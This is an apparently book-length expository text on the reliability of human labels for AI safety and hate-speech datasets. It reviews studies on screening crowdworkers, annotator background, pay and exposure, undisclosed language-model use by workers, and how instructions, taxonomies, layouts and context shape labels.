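The cheapest way to screen crowdworkers is to use the platform's records. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, requesters post tasks and can approve or reject each answer. They can also restrict a task to workers with enough approved answers and a high enough approval rate. According to *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021), three posts on MTurk's blog used a minimum of 5,000 approved answers and a fourth used 10,000. Reaching 5,000 takes more than two months of work, much of it badly paid.

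Workers' task counts and approval rates are a poor guide to quality. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a project in which eight crowdworkers labelled each Reddit post as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. Every worker had at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate, yet several of the most prolific were labelling without reading. The researchers think requesters rarely reject work because they fear bad reviews from workers.

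To find careless workers, the researchers calculated how often each person's label matched the majority of the other seven. They removed the low scorers and had the posts labelled again. Agreement rose from 0.746 to 0.866 in one batch and from 0.710 to 0.908 in another. Some of this rise is automatic, since removing people who disagree with the majority raises agreement whether or not the majority is right. The method can also miss careless workers, which matters for safety data. Most of the posts were "neither", so someone who always clicked "neither" would have matched the majority most of the time.

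Careless work can be very common. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), crowdworkers needed a 97% approval rate and had to explain each yes-or-no label in writing. The researchers read every answer and rejected 1,163 of 2,363, often because the explanation was meaningless or obviously pasted. Approved answers took three minutes on average, and the reported averages imply that rejected ones took about 1 minute 40 seconds. Most safety labelling doesn't require an explanation, so the same behaviour would be harder to spot.

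### How a qualification test works

A qualification test checks candidates on the task itself. The team chooses some items, labels them, and admits candidates whose answers match its own often enough.

Before 2022, OpenAI tested candidates when it hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers marked a set of prompts and replies as sensitive or not, ranked several replies by quality, and checked how often candidates agreed with them. They also graded candidates' written replies to sensitive prompts from 1 to 7 and asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge. The pass marks, which they applied flexibly, were 75% agreement and an average writing grade of 6.

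The contractors who passed the screening test later agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons between replies. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed on about 77%, so screening did not produce higher agreement on comparisons. It may still have improved the handling of sensitive content, which these figures don't measure.

Short tests often give the wrong result. Suppose a team wants annotators who label at least 80% of items correctly and sets the pass mark at 80%. The table shows how often two kinds of candidate would pass.

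| Candidate's true accuracy | 20 questions, 16 to pass | 100 questions, 80 to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | 93% |
| 70% | 24% | 2% |

With 20 questions, the test rejects about one in six good candidates and admits nearly a quarter of the weak ones. Lowering the pass mark means rejecting fewer good candidates but admitting more weak ones. Reducing both errors requires more questions or better ones.

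A safety test also needs plenty of harmful items. If the team drew 20 messages at random from production traffic, all of them would probably be harmless, and a candidate who always clicked "acceptable" would pass. The team should score the harmful items separately from the acceptable ones.

Easy questions and hard questions test different things. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, picked four test questions from items on which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly. Questions like these catch people who are not reading or have misunderstood the task. They reveal little about how someone will handle a borderline case. (With only two possible answers, one guesser in sixteen would also get all four right.)

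Hard questions are closer to the real work, but their "correct" answers may be the author's opinion. Suppose the test's author has marked the message about torching a truck as acceptable because a truck is property. A candidate who answers "harmful" has missed a rule if the instructions state it, but has only disagreed with the author if they don't. A team that screens on many such questions will get high agreement afterwards, partly because it has rejected the people who would have disagreed. One safeguard is to have several people answer the test independently before candidates take it, and to drop any question on which they differ and the written rules don't settle the answer.

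### Annotators' background and beliefs

In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) measured how far labels vary with annotators' politics and attitudes. They had 109 American crowdworkers label tweets directed at seven public figures. In the first round, each worker marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not. In the second, each sorted 15 other tweets into five kinds of hate speech or "not hate speech". Two of the researchers and a legal expert had set gold labels for all 140 tweets, marking 50 as hate speech. The workers then answered questionnaires about their personality, morals, politics and attitudes to women.

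| | Left-leaning (39 people) | Centre (23) | Right-leaning (47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched gold label, round 1 | 70.3% | 57.5% | 62.6% |
| Matched gold label, round 2 | 68.7% | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| Marked as hate speech, round 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% | 68.1% |

In both rounds, left-leaning workers matched the gold labels significantly more often than the other two groups. Right-leaning workers marked more tweets as hate speech than left-leaning workers (41.5% against 28.9% in the first round). This is surprising, since several workers said in separate interviews that they used the label sparingly because they believed in free speech.

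Carelessness may explain part of the gap. Five of the six options in the second round were kinds of hate speech, so someone clicking at random would mark 83% of tweets as hateful. The researchers used two attention checks and excluded nine workers who failed one, but two checks will not catch every careless worker. A repeat of the study would need a better measure of effort to separate the effect of politics from that of inattention.

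Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, which includes the belief that women need protection, marked more tweets as hateful (a correlation of 0.48) and matched the gold labels less often (−0.47). The strongest correlation was with "moral integrity", a questionnaire measure of how much people value acting on their principles. Workers who scored higher on it matched the gold labels less often (−0.61). Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that matching an expert requires people to suppress their own values. This is possible, but the correlations are based on self-reports and cannot establish cause.

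Differences like these would affect who passes a qualification test. Suppose a team had used the first round as a test with a pass mark of 65%. If each group's scores followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true, about two thirds of the left-leaning workers would have passed, compared with under half of the right-leaning workers and a quarter of the centrists. The left-leaning share of the pool would have risen from 36% to about 50%, even though the test included no questions about politics.

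Most safety datasets have too few annotators per item to detect such differences. Google researchers built DICES, a 2023 dataset of people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations, to address this. In one part, 123 Americans rated the same 350 conversations, and 104 raters remained after quality checks. The dataset includes every rating along with the rater's gender, age and ethnicity. Even 104 raters allow only a rough comparison between groups on a single conversation. If they were split evenly between two groups, the difference between the groups' rates of "unsafe" ratings would have a margin of error of up to 19 percentage points. Averaging over all 350 conversations reduces this error only to a limited extent, because the same 104 people rated every one.

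*How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025) examines how these differences arise. It draws on interviews with and observation of freelancers and outsourcing staff who worked on image data. Their backgrounds influenced their decisions, and social biases entered the data when clients' instructions did not account for this. The study can identify this mechanism but cannot measure the size of its effect, because it did not compare error rates.

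Demographic categories are crude proxies for people's views. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which crowdworkers from 50 countries rated how hateful comments were. Ratings differed significantly between countries, but more between individuals. In Hettiachchi and colleagues' own experiment, men and women matched the gold labels about equally often.

### Misunderstanding a rule and disagreeing with it

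Two annotators may label the same item differently because one has misunderstood the rule (error) or because they disagree about what counts as harm (subjectivity). These are two of the five sources of bad labels, and comparing groups' average labels cannot distinguish between them.

The interviews by Hettiachchi and colleagues with nine other crowdworkers include examples of both. One worker used little social media and looked up unfamiliar words in an online slang dictionary. The team could have supplied the knowledge she lacked. Another called hate speech rules "a thinly veiled attempt at censorship". A glossary would not resolve his objection, although he also said he would follow the instructions in order to be paid.

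A team can investigate why groups of annotators label differently by clarifying the rule and seeing which differences remain. In the first round of the tweet experiment, women marked 42.4% of tweets as hate speech and men 31.4%. In the second round, which had more specific categories and examples, this difference was no longer statistically significant, but the political differences remained. Men and women may therefore have interpreted the vague rule differently. But the annotators had already practised in the first round, and the second used different tweets, so either of these could also explain the change.

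Another approach is to divide the judgement into parts. Sang and Stanton developed 39 statements about a post, such as "This post encourages violence" and "This post shows bigotry", and had 170 people respond to them for one hateful and one neutral post. Age and personality were related to the answers and to the final label, though two posts are too few to establish how large these effects are in general. The method is still useful for diagnosing why annotators disagree. If two annotators agree that a post encourages violence but only one calls it hate speech, they have read it the same way but are applying different standards.

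A demographically varied pool helps when the team wants to know how different people react, as in descriptive annotation. It can also help in prescriptive annotation if some annotators know a dialect or recognise a coded insult that others would miss. It does not help much when everyone has the necessary knowledge and only has to apply a clear rule.

Variety in the pool can also disappear when the team combines the labels. Suppose a fifth of annotators recognise a certain insult. In a random panel of three, at least two will recognise it only about 10% of the time, so a majority vote will mislabel roughly nine in ten messages that contain it. Sending those messages to annotators who recognise the insult would work better, but the team would first have to identify the messages.

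### Pay, training and time

Workers have described their conditions in detail, but few studies measure how those conditions affect accuracy. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, who rated and improved chatbot replies for $15 an hour. Over three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which reduced his effective hourly rate to $11.25. This is strong evidence about one person's pay, but it doesn't establish whether his ratings suffered. They might have, because someone who isn't paid to study the instructions has a reason to skim them.

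Hettiachchi and colleagues' interviews with nine MTurk workers show a clearer link between pay and labels. All nine used the platform mainly for money. They expected requesters to refuse payment for answers that departed from the instructions, and most put the instructions ahead of their own views. One said, "Being subjective is a big no-no for me," and another said that requesters "are not looking for my opinion".

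Workers may report what they think the requester wants to hear. This is convenient for prescriptive annotation, but it is a serious problem for descriptive annotation because the team would see less disagreement than exists. Telling workers that there is no right answer will not be very convincing if the requester can still reject their work.

In *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report that Chinese annotation centres used compulsory unpaid retraining as a punishment, along with suspensions and pay deductions, to keep accuracy high. They describe these measures as often counterproductive, but base this judgement on fieldwork, not on a comparison of error rates.

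Annotators should be able to give requesters feedback as well as receive it. One interviewed crowdworker said she would normally message the requester when instructions were too thin, because earlier requesters had given poor guidance and then rejected the results. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) found that some platforms give workers no way to comment on a task. A team using such a platform loses an easy way to learn that its rules are unclear. On documentation, *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild et al., 2024) argues that crowdworkers know best how they made a dataset, but that requesters more often treat them as a source of bias than as experts.

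*Minority Reports* (2025) analyses records of high-volume annotation and finds that task switching, interruptions, specialisation and previous experience all affect performance. It also proposes using a model to predict when a worker's answer will be in the minority and cancelling those assignments in advance. This could save money on tasks with a clear answer, but on safety content it could also remove people who are usually outvoted because they see harms that others miss.

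There is less evidence on time limits. Workers in the tweet experiment spent about 15 seconds on each tweet, even when they had six categories. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, approved answers took half of the six-minute limit, so the limit probably caused few errors. Very fast answers are a useful warning sign, but a tight deadline would make careful annotators look careless.

### Exposure to disturbing material

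Safety annotators may spend hours reading threats or looking at violent images. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that employees in such roles may receive training and mental health support, while crowdworkers often do the work alone and unprepared. *Locating Risk* (2025) points out that platforms do not usually disclose how many such tasks they host, so nobody knows how many people this affects.

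One crowdworker interviewed by Hettiachchi and colleagues normally worked straight through a batch, but when labelling hate speech she left her computer about every 30 minutes because she found it exhausting. Her account is good evidence that the work distressed her, but only weak evidence about how accurate her labels were. To measure the effect on labels, a team could randomly assign annotators to different amounts of disturbing content and then give them all the same gold items.

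Exposure may also change who stays. Another worker said he left tasks that conflicted with his values. If the people most upset by violent content leave, those who remain may rate it as less severe and agree with one another more. This has not been shown, but a team can check by comparing the early labels of annotators who left with those of annotators who stayed.

Clear warnings, breaks and the freedom to stop without losing pay would be worth providing on ethical grounds even if they had no effect on the labels. Workers may find it hard to report problems. The union CWA, whose report collects testimony from North American data workers, wants them to be free to organise without fear of breaking restrictive non-disclosure agreements.

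### Rejecting workers for disagreement

*The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on nine months of fieldwork in China. It describes the managers mentioned earlier, who rejected annotators' work over low agreement even when the task was probably ambiguous.

An earlier paper from the same research project explains the pressure on managers. Clients typically required more than 95% accuracy, and some required 98% or 99%. If a batch fell short, it went back for revision or the project failed. (The vendors' own reviewers checked the work before the client saw it.)

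A 98% accuracy target can be impossible to meet when some messages are ambiguous. Suppose 50 messages in a batch of 1,000 are ambiguous, and a perfect annotator matches the client's answer on half of them by chance. The annotator will have 25 apparent errors and a measured accuracy of 97.5%, which misses the target. The only ways to pass are to fix the rule, remove the ambiguous messages, or learn to guess what the client would say. Learning to guess the client's answers raises measured accuracy without making the labels more valid.

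On MTurk, rejection has lasting effects because it lowers the worker's approval rate. If a requester rejects 50 tasks from a worker with 1,000 approved tasks and no previous rejections, the worker's rate falls to 95.2%, and they can no longer take tasks that require 98%. Getting back to 98% would take another 1,450 approved tasks with no further rejections.

Workers have reported mass rejections of their work. In Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*, members of a crowdworkers' organisation describe how a requester who had previously approved 99% of work immediately rejected everything they had submitted from a batch of more than 75,000 tasks. Turkopticon's *Mass rejections are still very real* describes a later case in which only some workers had their rejections reversed. These are the workers' own accounts, and the requesters' reasons are unknown.

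*Taking A HIT* (McInnis et al., 2016) analysed 437 comments by MTurk workers and traced unfair rejections to unclear instructions, badly designed tasks, technical faults and dishonest requesters. To protect themselves, workers avoided unfamiliar requesters and chose low-risk tasks. Labelling borderline safety content is a high-risk task, so a requester known for rejecting work over disagreements may drive away the most careful workers. A team that distrusts some labels can leave them out of the dataset but still pay for them, and reject work only when there is clear evidence of bad faith.

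### Undisclosed use of language models

A crowdworker can also ask a language model for the answer. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about 30% of workers did so on a summarising task. Asking workers not to use language models and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

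The most recent broad evidence that crowdworkers use language models comes from a survey of researchers that ran from August 2025 to March 2026. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) found that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had noticed such use. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that others had missed it. They also cite a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, another crowdwork platform, admitted using language models for open-ended questions.

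These figures concern written answers, where using a model saves a lot of effort, so they are not estimates for safety labels. Clicking "harmful" takes a second, so workers have less reason to ask a model, but some might still do it to avoid reading long or upsetting conversations. The 44% is also a share of researchers, not of workers or answers.

Model use is also harder to detect in labels than in written answers, because a label chosen with a click has no writing style to check. The researchers who noticed model use most often cited an AI-like writing style or unusually fast answers. Only five of the 44 used automated detectors, which are unreliable even on full paragraphs. Blocking copy and paste will not stop someone who photographs the screen. When they suspected model use, 57% of the 44 excluded the answers and 39% rejected the work, so some honest workers probably lost pay because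 of how they write.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for multiple-choice labels. A language model first labels the same items as the workers. The method then checks for agreement between workers that the model's answers do not explain.

Suppose the model marks 100 comments as toxic, and an honest worker and a colleague each mark 60 of them as toxic. They agree on 80 of the 100 comments. If the team compares the worker's label for one comment with the colleague's label for a different comment, the labels will match about 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The worker's score is the difference, 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. A worker who copies the model marks all 100 as toxic. Those labels match the colleague's 60% of the time, whether the two labels are for the same comment or different ones, so the score is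 zero. The team repeats this for the comments that the model marked as acceptable and combines the results.

To test the method, the researchers replaced some workers in real datasets with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured how often the method scored a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The result was 0.85 for hateful comments, 0.94 for offensive ones and 0.91 for toxic ones. An older method that ignores the model's answers did almost as well on these three, with 0.84, 0.92 and 0.89. The gap was much larger on comparisons of chatbot replies, where the new method achieved 0.85 and the older one 0.70.

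The method works best when the team correctly guesses which model the cheats are using. It may miss people who form their own view and then blend it with the model's. It also gives low scores to honest workers who happen to agree with the model nearly all the time, so a low score is a reason to look more closely, not proof of cheating. The simulation treated all the original workers as honest, although some may not have been.

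Undetected copying makes labels look more reliable than they are. If three annotators each independently copy the same model's answers on 30% of items, at least two of them will have copied on about 22% of items. If the model's answers are consistent, the copied labels will match and decide the majority vote, and the dataset will record the model's answers as a human consensus.

When annotators copy a model's answers, they also inflate its measured agreement with people. Suppose a model agrees with real human judgements 80% of the time, and 30% of the "human" labels are copies of its answers. The measured agreement will be 86% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 100%). A team using this figure to decide whether the model can replace its annotators would be more likely to conclude that it can.

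## Labelling instructions and task design

Even honest and attentive annotators will give different labels if the instructions leave the decision to them. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that a team should decide whether it wants these differences before it writes any instructions.

### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

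Prescriptive annotation, in which all annotators apply one written rule, suits a company that needs a classifier to enforce its own policy. Any disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule did not cover the case. Outsiders can also read the rule and object to it.

Descriptive annotation works more like a survey. It suits a team that wants to know how many users would find a chatbot's reply offensive, or which harms people disagree about. Röttger and colleagues cite an eight-country study in which people in every country saw support for mass murder as very harmful, but their views of sexually explicit language varied widely.

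Descriptive labels are harder to check because a label that differs from the rest may be a sincere minority opinion or a careless click, and low agreement does not mean poor work. A representative picture of opinion also takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. One project that Röttger and colleagues describe recruited 641 people but could afford to show them only 15 texts. Teams must keep every annotator's label, since a single final label would discard the range of opinion the survey was meant to capture.

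Many datasets fall between the two approaches. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse and could not clearly place two of them under either approach. One was Davidson and colleagues' widely used 2017 collection of tweets. Its annotators received a brief definition that depended partly on what they thought the writer intended. A company that trains a classifier on such labels cannot say which policy it is enforcing. A researcher studying public opinion cannot assume the labels reflect the annotators' own views, because some annotators were probably trying to follow the definition.

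### Detailed rules and short definitions

To see how much instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 British crowdworkers to three groups of 20 and had them each label the same 200 tweets from the Davidson collection as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
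| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed rules | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to any number of annotators. For each item, it uses the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label. If 15 of 20 people choose "hateful" and 5 choose "not hateful", 105 + 10 = 115 of the 190 possible pairs agree, or 61%. The observed agreement is the average of this share over all items, and the chance agreement is found by squaring each label's overall share and adding up the results. The formula is then the same as for Cohen's kappa.

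The descriptive group's results imply that people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67.4% of the time. The group's actual agreement was 73.9%, only slightly higher, so its kappa is (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674), or about 0.20.

The control group is the most informative. Its members answered the same question as the prescriptive group and saw a definition of hate speech (abuse aimed at a protected group, or at someone for belonging to one). Yet they agreed no more than the people asked for their own opinions, and the posts that divided them did not differ systematically from those that divided the opinion group. They had apparently fallen back on their own views. The prescriptive group's higher agreement therefore came from its detailed rules, not from being asked for an objective judgement.

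The effect may be smaller on ordinary traffic. Röttger and colleagues picked tweets on which the original three annotators had split two to one, so there was a lot of disagreement for the rules to remove.

A kappa of 0.78 also shows only that the annotators applied the rules consistently. The experiment had no independent gold labels, so it could not test whether the detailed rules identified hate speech more accurately.

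An earlier experiment cast doubt on whether short definitions make annotations more reliable. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 56 people 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis. A randomly chosen group saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet. For each tweet, participants answered whether it was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated its offensiveness from 1 to 6. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions and groups, and showing the definition did not consistently raise it.

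People who saw Twitter's definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% in the group that didn't see it. They also gave the same answer to the hate speech and banning questions 96% of the time, possibly because they applied Twitter's rule to both. These numbers are rough because the study used few people and tweets, but they suggest that a definition can shift opinions without making them more uniform.

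Expertise did not solve the problem either, as six researchers who knew the published definitions reached an alpha of only 0.38 on a larger set of tweets from the same collection. Ross and colleagues give the example "the refugees will live off our money", a generalisation that is arguably unfair. Twitter's definition covers direct attacks and threats, and it is not obvious whether this statement counts as an attack.

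### Categories, severity levels and borderline cases

OpenAI's 2022 moderation system used a taxonomy, a structured list of categories, with several levels in the larger ones.

| Category | Harmful levels, most severe first | Acceptable content nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | S3: involves minors; S2: acts that could be illegal in real life; S1: other erotic content | S0: non-erotic content, such as medical or educational material |
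| Hate | H2: threats or calls for violence; H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | H0.a: neutral mention of a group; H0.b: hate speech quoted in order to comment on it |
| Violence | V2: extremely graphic violence; V1: threats or support for violence | V0: neutral depictions in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic description of self-harm, or support for it | None listed |
| Harassment | Content that may torment or annoy people in real life | None listed |

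The last column probably prevents many mistakes. A post that quotes a slur to condemn it contains the same words as a hateful post. Without H0.b, each annotator would have to decide whether quoting a slur excuses its use.

With severity levels, an annotator who sees a stereotype as much less serious than a call for murder can record the difference instead of deciding whether both deserve the same label. According to Markov and colleagues, subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement and the number of unclear cases. They present this as a lesson from practice and report no experiment comparing labels with and without the levels.

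They also made the categories as mutually exclusive as they could. If a message fits two categories and the annotator can choose only one, two careful people may choose differently. For example, a call to kill members of an ethnic group is both hateful and violent, but it clearly belongs in H2.

Strictly exclusive classes can lose information, though. *HateDay* (2024) sorts tweets into three such classes. A tweet is hateful if it attacks or threatens people because of a characteristic such as race or gender, offensive if it contains other insults, threats or profanity, and neutral otherwise. The message about the truck would be labelled offensive, as would ordinary swearing, so a team that needed to find threats could not identify them from the labels.

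The three *HateDay* annotators for each language or country trained in a pilot phase, then agreed unanimously on 93.4% of tweets. The tweets were a random sample, so most were probably neutral, and high raw agreement is easy to reach on such content.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, considered mutually exclusive classes too restrictive and difficult for annotators, so they let people mark a tweet as both hate speech and offensive language. Annotators no longer have to choose between the two labels, but they may stop after finding one that fits.

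No taxonomy covers every message, so teams hold calibration sessions in which annotators and auditors review hard cases and refine the instructions. At OpenAI's regular sessions, participants discussed ambiguous messages and those on which outside annotators and OpenAI's own auditors had disagreed. The team then added clearer definitions and many examples of borderline cases.

Putting the change in writing matters most, because annotators who join later will not know the reason for a decision that an auditor only explained in a meeting. The team should also measure agreement afterwards on new messages. Everyone who attended will remember the answers to the old ones, so agreement on those will rise even if the rule is no clearer.

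Long instructions can settle rare cases, but only if annotators can find the relevant rule. Röttger and colleagues point out that annotators need training to apply long instructions, as well as enough time and a good enough interface to look things up while working.

### One message under two rules

Suppose annotators are given the instruction "Mark a message as violence if it threatens violence." Three annotators could all follow it and still disagree about the message "If he parks in my spot again I'm torching that truck." One thinks burning a truck is violence, another thinks violence means hurting people, and the third sees an angry joke that nobody would act on.

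OpenAI's taxonomy would narrow the problem but not quite solve it. It covers threats, but its definition of violence refers to physical violence and leaves open whether property damage counts. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that context can also change the right answer. For example, "I will kill you" would count as violent under their taxonomy, although it might be fine in a novel.

In a calibration session, the annotators explain what they had to guess, and the team answers each question in writing.

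| What the annotators had to guess | Revised rule |
|---|---|
| Does a threat against property count? | Yes, if the act could injure someone, as fire or explosives could |
| Does "if" make it harmless? | No, conditional threats count |
| What if it is a joke? | Mark it as acceptable only if the conversation on the screen makes the joke clear |
| How severe is it? | V1, or V2 if the description is extremely graphic |

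The team also adds three borderline examples. "I'm going to key his car" is not violence, because scratching paint is unlikely to injure anyone. "He said he'd torch my truck" is V0, because the writer is reporting a threat. "I could murder a pizza" is acceptable.

The three annotators label the message again, and all choose V1 because fire can injure people, the condition makes no difference, and nothing on the screen suggests a joke. If the screen had included the ten earlier messages in which the user jokes about a brother's parking, all three would have chosen "acceptable".

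But the team could have written the opposite rule, that only threats against people count, and the annotators would have agreed just as unanimously that the message was acceptable. To choose between the rules, the team has to consider what the classifier is for, such as warning of danger or removing abuse.

The revised rule also has gaps. It doesn't cover a player planning to torch a truck in a video game, for example, so annotators would have to raise that case at the next session. Röttger and colleagues expect some personal judgement to remain however long the rules become, and they recommend a varied group of annotators even for prescriptive work. The rules will also have to change after the classifier is in use, as new products and new kinds of abuse appear.

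### Five layouts for the same task

Two teams with identical rules can get different labels if they arrange the questions differently. Kern and colleagues tested this with 3,000 tweets, also from the Davidson collection, and 917 American crowdworkers. Everyone read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three labels per tweet for each layout.

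| Layout | Marked as offensive | Marked as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: for each tweet, hate speech, then offensive language on a second screen | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: for each tweet, offensive language, then hate speech on a second screen | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: hate speech for up to 50 tweets, then offensive language for the same tweets | 54.4% | 33.5% |
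| E: offensive language for up to 50 tweets, then hate speech for the same tweets | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Layout D produced a quarter more hate speech labels than layout A, with the same tweets and definitions. A change in screen layout, like the new reviewer training at Meta, could therefore raise a platform's measured prevalence of hate speech. The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary posts, because Kern and colleagues chose a sample with many tweets that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

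Layout A requires the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common in practice. They suggest that its rates were low because annotators may have picked one label and moved on even when both applied, and because seeing the two options together may have led them to focus on the difference between hate speech and offensive language. The hate speech button always came first, so its position could also have mattered. The researchers regretted not including a sixth layout with the buttons reversed.

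The direction of these effects is hard to predict. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, putting both questions on one screen produced *more* offensive language labels than splitting them (40.0%, versus 35.4% and 33.8%). Teams should therefore not copy a correction factor from someone else's experiment.

Kern and colleagues also compared the majority label for each tweet across layouts. Alpha between pairs of layouts was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Part of this disagreement must come from having different people in each group, but the experiment had no second group using the same layout, so we can't tell how much. The random assignment still supports the comparison of overall label rates.

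The researchers then trained classifiers on each layout's labels by fine-tuning BERT, a language model from 2018, ten times per layout. They tested the classifiers on held-out tweets with labels from all five layouts and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. For offensive language, the classifiers trained on layout A scored 0.772 and the others scored 0.792 to 0.802. For hate speech, scores ranged from 0.681 with layout C to 0.704 with layout B.

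These differences are modest, and a lower score means only that a model matched the pooled labels less well. The same models also scored differently depending on which layout had produced the test labels, and they did not do best on labels from the layout used for their training labels. Part of a classifier's benchmark score may therefore reflect the layout that the benchmark's annotators used.

No layout was clearly best. Kern and colleagues recommend using several for the same dataset, so that one layout's quirks do not affect every label. At a minimum, a team should record its layout and keep it fixed while measuring changes over time.

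### Item order and fatigue

In layouts D and E, annotators went through the same tweets twice, once to label hate speech and once to label offensive language. They marked each less often when it came second (54.4% against 59.0% for offensive language, and 31.8% against 33.5% for hate speech). Kern and colleagues propose fatigue as an explanation for the weaker results from these layouts, but they did not test it. Tired annotators might skim and click "no". However, by the second pass, annotators had also already read each tweet and answered another question about it, which could have changed their answers even without fatigue.

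A team can easily test whether a message's position in the session affects its label by giving each annotator the messages in a different random order and comparing labels from the start and end of the session. Suppose annotators mark 10% of the first hundred messages as harmful and 7% of the last hundred. The content is the same on average, so the drop comes from position. Gold items scattered through the session then show whether the annotators are missing more harm or raising fewer false alarms.

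Unless messages are shown in random order, the effect of a message's position can't be separated from the effect of its content. Röttger and colleagues showed every annotator the tweets in the same order. This kept the comparison between the three groups fair, but a message that looks unusually divisive in their data may look that way only because it came late.

Neighbouring messages may also affect how annotators label a message. Active learning filled OpenAI's batches with harmful content, and a remark about a truck could look mild after a run of graphic threats. Shuffling the random and high-scoring messages together would at least give them all similar neighbours.

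### How much of the conversation to show

The revised rule for the truck depends on what else is on the screen. *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (Pérez, Luque and colleagues, 2022) studied Spanish-language replies to newspapers' posts on Twitter, where context matters a great deal. A reply such as "Send them back" is harmless under a story about faulty medical supplies but may be hateful under one about migrants.

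Native speakers labelled the replies with the newspaper's post and article as context. The researchers then trained classifiers with and without this context. Adding it raised macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, by 4.2 points for deciding whether a reply was hateful and by 5.5 points for the finer task of deciding which groups it attacked and whether it called for action. The labels therefore depended on information that was not in the replies. The result is weaker evidence about content that stands on its own, and other studies have been less encouraging. Pérez and colleagues describe one by Pavlopoulos and colleagues in which people seemed to use the conversation when judging toxicity, but classifiers gained little from it.

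Reviewers sometimes cannot decide on a label without more context. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content using Large Language Models*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues at Google (2024) reviewed 400 comments on which a language model and the company's human raters had disagreed. The researchers could not settle 16% of the comments about violent extremism, 10% about harassment, 8% about hate speech and 5% about election misinformation, because important context was missing. These were disputed comments, so the share among all comments would be lower.

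Showing annotators the whole conversation is slow, because ten earlier messages can take far longer to read than the one that needs a label. A team can find out which messages are worth the extra reading with a method that Pérez and colleagues attribute to Xenos and colleagues. One group of annotators labels a sample with context, and another labels the same sample without it. The difference between the two groups' labels shows how sensitive each message is to context. If the groups differ mainly on replies containing "they" or "that", for example, the team could show the conversation only for those replies.

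A classifier can also learn the wrong rule from correct labels if it receives less context than the annotators did. Suppose annotators see the whole conversation and mark the truck message as a joke, but the classifier receives only the message. It will learn that a threat to burn a truck is acceptable, and may then miss a real one. If the annotators also see only the message, the labels will match the classifier's input, but some will be wrong. The best solution is to give the classifier the whole conversation. If that is impossible, the team should record what the annotators saw and accept that the classifier will make mistakes on these messages.

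### Rating severity and comparing pairs

A team can assess how harmful something is by asking annotators to rate it on a scale, such as 1 to 5, or by showing them two items and asking which is worse.

Ratings are quick, but people use scales differently. One annotator might give the truck message a 2 and another a 4, although both consider it worse than "I'm going to key his car" and less serious than "I will kill you tonight." Asking them to compare the messages would record the order they agree on. Ross and colleagues concluded that researchers might do better to predict how hateful a message is than whether it is hateful. But the offensiveness ratings in their own experiment had an alpha below 0.3, so a finer scale alone did not produce reliable labels.

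Pairwise comparisons have two drawbacks. A thousand items form 499,500 pairs, so a team can label only a small fraction of them and has to estimate the rest of the order. The order also has no threshold, so a moderator cannot use it alone to decide which messages to remove.

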